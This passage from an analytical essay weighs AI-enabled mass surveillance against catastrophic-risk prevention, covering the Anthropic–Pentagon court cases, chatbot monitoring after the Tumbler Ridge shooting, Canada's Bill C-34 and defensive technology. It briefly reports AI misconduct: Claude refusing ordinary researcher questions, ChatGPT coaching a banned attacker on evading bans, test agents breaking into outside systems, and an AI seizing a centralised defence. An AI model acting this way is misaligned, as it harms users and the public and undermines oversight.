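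In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. After the designation, the department had continued to negotiate with Anthropic and had written that the two sides were "very close", which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

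The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the government.

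Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers a risk from "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, and that the company's public advocacy had nothing to do with it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

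The courts also read some of the evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit relied on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin described what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model, and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The D.C. Circuit also accepted evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms, although Amodei had stated in February that the company had never objected to particular operations.

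Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation remained in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocked the first.

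In both cases, the courts were deciding how far the government may go in excluding or punishing a supplier that will not help it use AI to watch Americans, not whether the government may use AI that way.

### Who should decide

The department's best argument concerns control. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Dwarkesh, who sides with Anthropic, finds this a persuasive reason not to buy from the company. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk judged that Congress had not approved a war. No army could safely depend on a service with that condition, however reasonable it sounds. But Dwarkesh objects to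 the attempt to ruin a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. Lin made a similar distinction when she wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor.

Anthropic argues that "lawful" is too low a standard while the law lags behind the technology. A contract permitting every lawful use would permit analyzing purchased data on millions of people, which is currently lawful. This argument supports a new law more strongly than a company veto. Voters did not choose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another chief executive might set much less appealing limits.

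Anthropic is also an interested party. It markets itself as a developer that takes safety seriously, and Amodei's public statements helped make its case in a dispute that soon reached the courts. But the refusal was expensive. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A loss of that size makes it less likely that Anthropic refused only for publicity, although the figures are its own.

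Other companies accepted the department's approach. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the value of that ban depends on whether it covers purchased data.

One company's refusal cannot prevent AI surveillance when eight suppliers are available. Dwarkesh thinks even a united refusal by the leading companies would only delay it, because by 2028 the government could use an open-weight model good enough to take notes on a camera feed. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also deter other companies from refusing. Seventeen former officials warn in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that no company can keep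 a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

### Chilling effects

Surveillance can do harm even if officials follow every rule. Schneier and the legal scholar Jonathon Penney argue that constant automated enforcement chills dissent and social change. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful acts for fear of how someone might judge or use them. For example, a civil servant might skip a legal protest because she expects software to recognise her face and keep the record for years.

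The argument about social change also applies to illegal acts. Gay sex was still a crime in some American states until 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws. By then many gay couples had lived together openly for years, which helped change their neighbours' minds. They could do so partly because the police rarely enforced those laws. If software had reported every offence, many couples would have hidden or gone to prison, and public opinion might have taken much longer to change.

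Bostrom could reply that his system would suppress only acts that almost everyone condemns, such as preparing a plague. That limit would protect people who break a disputed law, as long as later governments kept to it. It would do less to reduce the chilling effect, because people who know a camera is recording them cannot be sure what a later official will look for.

The best-known measurement comes from Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia. He tracked monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views then fell abruptly by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

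The timing is good but not conclusive evidence that news of surveillance discouraged some people from reading about lawful subjects. Page counts don't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism may have faded for other reasons. The study also measured a response to publicity, so a secret programme might have no such effect until someone exposed it. Penney and Schneier's larger claim, that constant enforcement slows social change, depends more on history and reasoning than on measurements like this one.

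### What to prohibit

The proposal closest to becoming law would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have done this for certain sensitive data, passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in July 2026. Tech Justice Law and more than 130 other organisations have asked congressional leaders to attach the same reform to any renewal of Section 702, a law on foreign intelligence surveillance.

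A ban on purchases would not cover public recordings, so it would not prevent Amodei's street-corner example. Stanley's proposal to ban video analytics for mass surveillance would cover cameras but not a network of microphones. Amodei wants civil liberties legislation against AI-powered abuses, or perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo, and he argues that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity.

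Definitions matter more as a prohibition gets broader. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" would achieve little if the government could exclude purchased data from the term, as the Pentagon does now. Just Security argues that the law should apply whenever an agency collects and analyzes vast quantities of Americans' information, however it obtained the information. That would close more gaps, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much information is too much, and whether a search for every car near a murder scene is mass surveillance or ordinary police work.

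### If the threat of mass death were proven

Suppose tests showed that a freely available AI model could guide almost anyone through making a pathogen that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and that only continuous monitoring could catch the makers in time. Some opponents of mass surveillance would still refuse it, while others would accept it if the proof were good enough.

Amodei has said things that fit both positions. He calls domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate" and wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He makes no exception there for emergencies. But in the same essay's discussion of AI regulation, he says that much stronger government action may eventually be justified. That would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists today, and enough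 detail about the danger to write rules that might work. He does not say whether such evidence could ever justify domestic mass surveillance.

One defence of an absolute line is that governments would abuse any exception. Dwarkesh warns that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants. The Anthropic case gives this some support. Lin found that officials had invoked national security to punish a critic, although the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's concerns as reasonable. But the risk of abuse is an argument about consequences, and a sufficiently terrible threat could outweigh it. Anyone who holds the line in every case has to believe that watching everyone is wrong regardless of how many lives it saves. At Bostrom's threshold for devastation, that means accepting about 1.2 billion deaths. Persson and Savulescu would add that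 there is no moral right to privacy to justify such a sacrifice.

People who demand stronger proof avoid that conclusion. They can ask a government to show that the threat is real, that monitoring would stop it and that nothing less intrusive would. A frightening laboratory result would satisfy only the first condition. But Bostrom expects a worldwide system to take many years to build, and proof might arrive only weeks before the first attack. People who wait for proof can reduce the risk of acting too late by testing models early and putting narrower protections in place, but they have to accept some of that risk. Bostrom would instead accept the risk of building a system of repression against a danger that never appears.

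Both groups can support a ban today, since nobody has met that standard of proof, but they have reason to disagree about its form. Congress could repeal an ordinary law soon after convincing evidence appeared, but it could also repeal it in a panic after a single attack. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, since a further amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. This difficulty would protect people from a frightened majority, but it would also delay the response if the danger were real.

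## The case for watching the use of AI instead of the population

Opponents of mass surveillance still need some way to stop attackers. One proposal is to monitor the use of AI instead of the population. If attackers become more dangerous because an AI model helps them, the company that runs the model can withhold that help. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, record what users ask for and report the most alarming cases to the police, without watching anyone who does not use its service.

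Provider monitoring is an AI company's automated or human review of how customers use its models. It resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis, because both put checks on something an attacker may need. Provider monitoring doesn't protect against someone who can carry out an attack without an AI model.

### From refusal to referral

Developers first train a model to refuse certain requests. Amodei writes that Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have, contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. He says users can "jailbreak" any model, or trick it into breaking its rules. Anthropic therefore added classifiers to detect bioweapon-related output in mid-2025. He says they have held up well against sophisticated attempts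 to get past them, though this is the company's judgement of its own product.

If software flags an account, an employee may read the conversations and decide whether the user has broken the rules. The company can then suspend the account or, in the most serious cases, report the user to the police.

Blocking an answer intrudes much less than reporting a person to the police. A classifier can stop a dangerous output without anyone storing the conversation or learning who asked, but the police can do little with a referral without a name or record. The target of a bioweapon classifier, dangerous technical knowledge, is also fairly well defined. Employees deciding on a referral have to judge whether someone means to hurt another person, which is hard because people also write violent things out of anger or despair, or for a novel. The case for provider monitoring is therefore strongest for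 refusals and classifiers, which withhold the ability that AI would add.

Amodei writes that in some models these classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of inference, the computing a model does to answer its users. Staff who review accounts cost extra. The expense is small compared with that of any scheme for watching a whole population, but it matters to companies that compete on price. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers, although everyone would be safer if all companies kept theirs. When he wrote in January 2026, some companies had never installed classifiers, and nothing required the others to keep theirs.

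Refusals seem to vary as well. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* describes evidence to the British public inquiry that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. It reports that the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. The article gets the month of another attack wrong, so its figures may also be unreliable. A refusal rate is also a poor measure of how much a model helps attackers unless we know the questions, because some answers would give an attacker only what he could find in a library.

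### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at a family home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police, as newspapers soon reported and the company has confirmed.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the account in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. They closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

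OpenAI has not published the conversations. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, says the conversations described violent scenarios. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers from two McGill University researchers, says the software flagged the conversations several times. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which also draws on the Journal. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

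The standard at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended a high threshold because unannounced police visits to someone's home can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns.

The software found the attacker, and the employees who read the conversations saw enough to close the account. The information did not reach the police because the case fell below the threshold for a referral. It is much less certain that a referral would have saved anyone. The police would have received the warning seven or eight months before the attack, and nobody can be sure what they would have found then or what the law would have let them do. They might have connected the warning with other signs. The games company Roblox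 had also banned the attacker over a virtual shooting spree, and posts on other sites showed an interest in mass shooters.

The ban achieved little. The attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company found it only after the police released the attacker's name. A later Mother Jones investigation found that ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The MobileSyrup article adds that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting. A suspension with no further action can leave the public worse informed than before, because the user carries on elsewhere and the company no longer knows who the user is.

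### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags an account.

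The letter says that work on the criteria began "several months ago", so OpenAI may have adopted a looser standard before the shooting without applying it to accounts it had already closed. Solomon tried to address this in March. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

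OpenAI later added measures that don't involve the police. Its alerts to parents had covered signs of self-harm, and in July 2026 it extended them to violations of its rules on violence, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *OpenAI, ChatGPT ebeveyn bildirimlerini şiddet ihlalleri için genişletiyor*. On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and that it was working on ways for ChatGPT to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

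These limits burden many people who have done nothing wrong, such as a student writing about a historical massacre. The burden is light because the same facts are available elsewhere, but this also makes the limits less effective against a determined attacker.

### The Canadian bill

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error" and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of online harm.

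The bill, as published on the Parliament of Canada's website, would require large chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The service would have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The same rule would cover suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

The bill is more cautious on police referrals. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. Companies would have to disclose their own criteria, if they have any, and how many notifications they made. The published version of these disclosures would leave out the circumstances of each case. The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. This wording does not mention imminence, so it could cover far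 more conversations than the standard OpenAI applied in 2025.

The bill also says that nothing in it requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. This is in tension with the duty to interrupt, because software cannot detect a threat without examining what the user writes. The two provisions can be compatible if the chatbot responds within the conversation and sends nothing to anyone else. Whether companies would limit themselves to that depends on how they judge their legal risk.

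Bill C-34 is not yet law. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported on 19 November that it was before a committee of the House of Commons and still had to pass both the House and the Senate. Geist gave evidence to the committee at the start of December and raised the many issues that the bill leaves to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). In June, officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so the scheme would come into force around the end of 2028.

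### How often companies report users

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It published no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no earlier figure for comparison. The company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

Referrals are rare relative to the number of users. O'Leary refers in the letter to hundreds of millions of users. If there were 400 million, 200 referrals in three months would be one for every 2 million users. But the number of referrals cannot show how well the system works. That would require knowing how many referred users were dangerous, how many dangerous users the company missed and what the police did with each report.

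Anthropic has published less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which the company reported Claude users to the police, one of them over an alleged threat to its chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbots, found no published threshold for either referral.

One OpenAI referral did lead to a conviction of sorts. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, says federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages in May. An officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning, though others might have seen venting. The police checked on the woman, who had saved many threatening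 messages he had sent her directly, and arrested him.

He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation with no felony conviction on his record. His lawyer said he had no criminal history and owned no gun, according to Super Express' *25-latek planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki. Jego rozmowy z ChatGPT trafiły do FBI*. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the referral brought the police to a woman who was already being harassed and had been too frightened to end the relationship in person. Her own evidence also gave the police grounds to act without relying on a chatbot log.

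The case also gives some idea of how long companies keep conversations, since OpenAI could supply two months of them. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI could still give the police information about an account it had closed the previous June, and Solomon assumed in the request that the company had kept a year of flagged messages. Keeping records for a long time lets a company correct an earlier mistake, but it also leaves more for a thief, a court or a later government to obtain. Bill C-34 would push companies to keep more, because they would have to hold all the records needed to show that they were complying.

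### When a company's monitoring becomes mass surveillance

A classifier that reads every conversation is already a form of mass surveillance, although it covers only the users of one service and most of its results lead to nothing more than a refusal.

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and thoughts they have told nobody else. Bill C-34 would not apply to private messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Signal, but its chatbot rules contain no similar exemption. The law would therefore cover a threat typed to a chatbot but not the same words sent to a friend on one of these apps. The government can argue that a friend may raise the alarm, while a chatbot will do so only if somebody designs it to, but many users probably expect more privacy from software than from a friend.

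The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues in a report on the bill that its measures, which include unspecified monitoring duties for chatbots, unjustifiably limit the right to privacy (its fullest statement of the case is JCCF (2026)). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue give a company good reason to restrict and report too much. A wrongful report would lead to a complaint from one user, while a missed attacker could lead to lawsuits and a fine.

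A company, or a government pressuring it, could also use the software to detect planned protests instead of planned violence. That might require little more than new instructions for the classifier, and users would have no way to notice.

Defenders of provider monitoring can reply that a company cannot arrest anyone and that users can leave. A company can also limit what the monitoring reveals. It could have a model summarise each conversation without identifying details, sort the summaries by subject and show employees only groups of summaries that come from at least, say, 1,000 users. Employees might learn that questions about a certain toxin had tripled in a month and tighten the classifier without learning who had asked.

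This aggregate analysis helps a company discover new forms of misuse and tell the public about them. It cannot identify a lone attacker, because the minimum group size is meant to hide individuals. It also fails to protect users' privacy if the summaries include identifying details or if employees can freely open the underlying conversations. A company that wants to make referrals therefore needs a second system that identifies individuals, and its users' privacy depends on how rarely it uses that system and who checks it.

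Outside checks have proved hard to establish. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons, but the dispute shows why a promise of careful internal review is not enough.

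### People who confide in a chatbot

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants her violent husband dead, but she has no plan and will not hurt him. Under a loose standard, a reviewer might refer her to the police. Officers who came to ask about the message could reveal it to her husband, which would put her in more danger than before.

The harm would spread beyond the people companies report. If users believe that an angry sentence may lead to a police visit, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who might have accepted help. The company would then lose the signals it hoped to collect. Since attackers are so rare among hundreds of millions of users, even a careful reviewer who lowers the threshold for reporting will mostly report more people like the woman in the example.

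Leaving troubled users alone can also harm them. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the House of Commons committee that chatbots had given children detailed advice on harming themselves. She supports the bill because it combines many measures. A reasonable system would try the gentler measures first. The chatbot could stop and offer a human counsellor, and the company could alert a teenager's parent. The police would become involved only if a trained person saw a serious danger to somebody else.

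Such judgements take time. The company could examine only a small fraction of flagged accounts if a dozen employees had to debate each one, as they did before Tumbler Ridge.

### What providers cannot see

Monitoring by an AI provider misses anyone whose use of the model the provider cannot see. Anthropic could not see how the US Department of War used Claude, so its monitoring offered no protection against misuse by the government.

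Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved no malicious customer. AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations, and monitoring citizens would not have caught them.

Bill C-34 would leave open the largest gap, which is the use of open-weight models on private computers. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains that the bill covers only systems that communicate over the internet and are available to the public through a website or app. Strict rules for the large services may also push people elsewhere. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expects the bill to drive children to smaller and riskier platforms, and attackers have a stronger reason to move than children do. He thinks Canada would find it virtually impossible to block these platforms.

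An attacker who switches to an open-weight model to avoid monitoring loses some of the help that made AI dangerous if the best open-weight model is much less capable than the best commercial one. The classifiers on commercial models would then still prevent some attacks, although reviewers would never see the conversations of the most careful attackers. If the two are about equally capable, the attacker loses almost nothing by switching, and the people still being monitored are mainly impulsive, unaware of the monitoring, or innocent.

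## The case for defences that need no watching

An air filter removes the same share of a pathogen whether the person who made it used a monitored chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. Such defences could protect people from attackers whom no AI company can monitor, without anyone having to identify them first. Their best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who also supports pandemic research through a fund called Balvi.

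### Defensive accelerationism

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin called his position d/acc, usually short for defensive accelerationism, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology in general to advance faster. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), restates a second condition, that these technologies should not require giving more power to central authorities.

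Nielsen points out that the first condition overlaps with Bostrom's advice to favour protective technologies. Bostrom expects this mostly to buy time, but Buterin hopes for more, because he believes the ease of defence shapes politics. In his view, if attack is easy, people risk repeated disasters until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in power. They can manage without such a protector if defence is easy. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive while it left most power to its cantons. The example is weak evidence at best, since North Korea is also mountainous and its government is highly centralised.

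Buterin treats Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an example of defence without decentralisation. He objects that central authority is often the source of the danger. Governments funded research that may have started the Covid pandemic, he writes, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first claim is still disputed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which an AI system wipes out humanity, he adds that universal surveillance is unworkable unless one power dominates the rest, and that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down every wolf. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the related idea of "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

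### Why great harm need not mean watching everyone

The argument for universal surveillance is that because one person can do enormous harm, somebody must watch everyone. This assumes that an attack, once launched, will succeed. Surveillance is meant to prevent almost all attacks, while defence reduces the damage each attack does.

Contagious disease shows how large the difference can be. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each person infected at the start leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including their own. If better air and quick testing brought *R* down to 0.8, that average would be five, so an attacker who infected 100 people directly would cause about 500 cases. If all 8,000 plotters in Bostrom's one-in-a-million estimate did the same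 and the police caught none of them, they would cause about 4 million cases. Even if every case were fatal, the toll would be far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

A defence has to suit the weapon, however. Buterin says his biological measures would not cover insect-sized killer drones or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that living things might be unable to break down. An attacker blocked by one defence may try a different weapon. A defence therefore removes the need for surveillance only against the weapons it stops, and Bostrom's argument still applies to any weapon that has no defence.

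### Cleaner air and early detection

Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. At a rate of six, a room gets the equivalent of six times its volume in clean air every hour. If the air is well mixed, raising the rate from two to eight cuts the amount of virus people breathe in to about a quarter, although someone talking face to face with an infected person benefits less.

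According to *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, filters can provide 8 to 12 equivalent air changes per hour at reasonable cost, and germicidal ultraviolet light can exceed 20 while using less energy and making no noise. Filters also remove smoke and dust, so they are useful even without a pandemic. Some ultraviolet lamps shine only above head height. Others use shorter wavelengths, known as far-UVC, that may be safe to shine on people, but researchers are still unsure about the effects of long-term exposure and whether the light creates indoor pollution.

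Early detection depends on finding new viruses. An ordinary PCR test copies known genetic sequences, so it can miss a new virus. Broader sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting particular viruses. Buterin wants this sequencing to run continuously in the environment, along with passive tests that let people find out within hours that they are infected.

He estimates that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system one and a half times. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Measles usually has an *R* of about 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, so dividing it by 18 would just about stop an outbreak, but dividing it by 10 would still let one grow. The three factors are also illustrations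 rather than measurements, and multiplying them assumes that each works as well in combination as alone.

### Can the defence move fast enough?

Amodei doubts that such defences can keep up with a pathogen that spreads by itself. He argues that unless detection, vaccination and treatment across large numbers of people are "lightning quick", much of the damage will already be done. He accepts that technology might eventually shift the balance towards defence, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

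Decentralists reply that much of the organising can happen before the attack. Filters that are already running reduce the spread of a new virus before anyone knows it exists. Buterin takes inspiration from the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply. People who drank the water did not have to diagnose anything or change their behaviour. Public authorities built many of those waterworks, which suggests that some defences need a government to install them but not to watch anybody.

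That answers Amodei's point about air better than his point about vaccines. Buterin imagines a vaccine or other protection that people could make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of a pandemic starting. But people would still have to take it, and *Ending respiratory infections* treats 60 per cent uptake as a realistic ceiling. It argues for air disinfection alongside any shot or pill. If 60 per cent of people took a drug that blocked 90 per cent of infections, 46 per cent of the original risk would remain, and a virus with an *R* of 3 would still spread, with an *R* of about 1.4.

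Buterin also argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an attacker, by which he means an AI system that already holds a powerful position and could lose it. The argument is much weaker for the people Bostrom worries about, whom no punishment deters, although some of them might abandon a plan that seemed likely to fail.

### How little of it exists

The evidence on deployment favours Amodei. The cheapest way to clean the air in a large building is to put better filters in its existing ducts. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* says the finest grade most systems can handle removes at least half the particles that pass through. But buildings with ducts may account for only 6 to 20 per cent of the world's indoor hours, and the paper takes that range from three AI models' guesses, not a survey. If the highest guess is right and transmission follows indoor hours, a fourfold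 improvement in every ducted building would cut total transmission by only 15 per cent. Everywhere else would need standalone filters or lamps.

Equipment can also fail unnoticed. According to the same post, when an ultraviolet lamp inside a duct fails, the air keeps flowing untreated and nobody can see the difference. A passive defence therefore still needs inspectors, but they inspect machines rather than people.

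Vaccines are further from Buterin's one-month goal. Balvi was already funding PopVax, which develops open-source vaccines, when Buterin wrote his 2023 essay. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* later reported that PopVax's Covid vaccine was heading for clinical trials in Australia. This is progress, but it does not show that the vaccine protects people or that anyone could repeat the work in weeks.

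Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He noted in January 2026 that no federal rule required American suppliers to screen their orders.

Nielsen's explanation for this kind of neglect is that safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it. An office owner who installs filters pays the whole bill, but much of the benefit goes to people the office workers would otherwise have infected at home or on the bus. In 2023 he thought neither Bostrom nor Buterin had solved this problem, and he suggested taxing harmful technologies, perhaps including an "AI danger tax".

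Buterin has since worked on ways to pay for public goods without leaving the choice to a central planner. In his "deep funding" scheme, jurors compare the value of a few pairs of projects, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the organisers favour the models that best match the jurors. The scheme might help to finance an open-source vaccine, but it seems unlikely to pay for refitting most of the world's buildings. A building code would probably do more, but a state would have to enforce it.

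### Repairing software before an attack

This approach may suit computer security better. Amodei sees some hope of defences keeping up with AI-led cyberattacks, which he thinks are much less likely to kill as many people as a pandemic.

Some mistakes in a program let an outsider read data or take control of the machine. If only attackers have an AI model that finds these flaws, they will find many ways in. If developers have it too, they can run it each time they change the code and repair what it finds before they release the program. Buterin expects this to favour defence in the end, because the developer can search first and one repair protects every user who installs it.

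Two other techniques limit the damage from flaws that remain. Sandboxing isolates a program, so that an attacker who breaks into a web page cannot reach the rest of the computer. Formal verification proves mathematically that code meets a written specification. Neither requires knowing who the attackers are.

Buterin expects flaws to persist where people cannot specify exactly what they want, and in unimportant programs whose makers would rather spend money on new features. He thinks neither exception applies to the core of a system that keeps people alive. He concedes this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. Stronger evidence is that hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency have been open for years to any thief with enough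 skill, and most of the money is still there.

When a developer repairs a program, the copies already in use still need the repair. A hospital may run an old scanner whose maker has gone out of business, or postpone an update because it cannot switch the machine off. This is a milder form of Amodei's problem of organising many people. Buterin proposes making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and causes catastrophic harm. That would give owners a strong reason to install repairs, but a small clinic might not be able to afford either the repairs or the liability.

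### Monitoring places and monitoring people

Environmental monitoring means testing air, water or waste for a danger without trying to identify the people it came from. Suppose a laboratory tests the sewage of a city of 100,000 people for a virus every day. A positive result shows that the virus has reached the city, and hospitals can prepare without anyone knowing who is infected.

Sewage testing protects privacy by mixing waste from many people in each sample. If the laboratory goes from testing districts to testing buildings and then flats, the same tests will end up monitoring individual households. Sewage also contains human DNA and traces of drugs, so the police might find other uses for a sample that health officials took to look for viruses. A minimum number of people per sample would protect privacy, as a minimum group size does for summaries of chatbot conversations, but the people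 who set either minimum can lower it.

Some of Buterin's own proposals need information about individuals. The threefold reduction he attributes to early warnings requires infected people to learn that they are infected. A home tester that shows the result only to its owner involves no surveillance, but if it also sends the result to the health authority, an official might order the owner to stay indoors. In a story Buterin sets in 2042, people choose whether to wear a mask or stay at home, and 60 per cent compliance is enough because filters have already slowed the disease. If the filters were less effective, compulsion would be more tempting.

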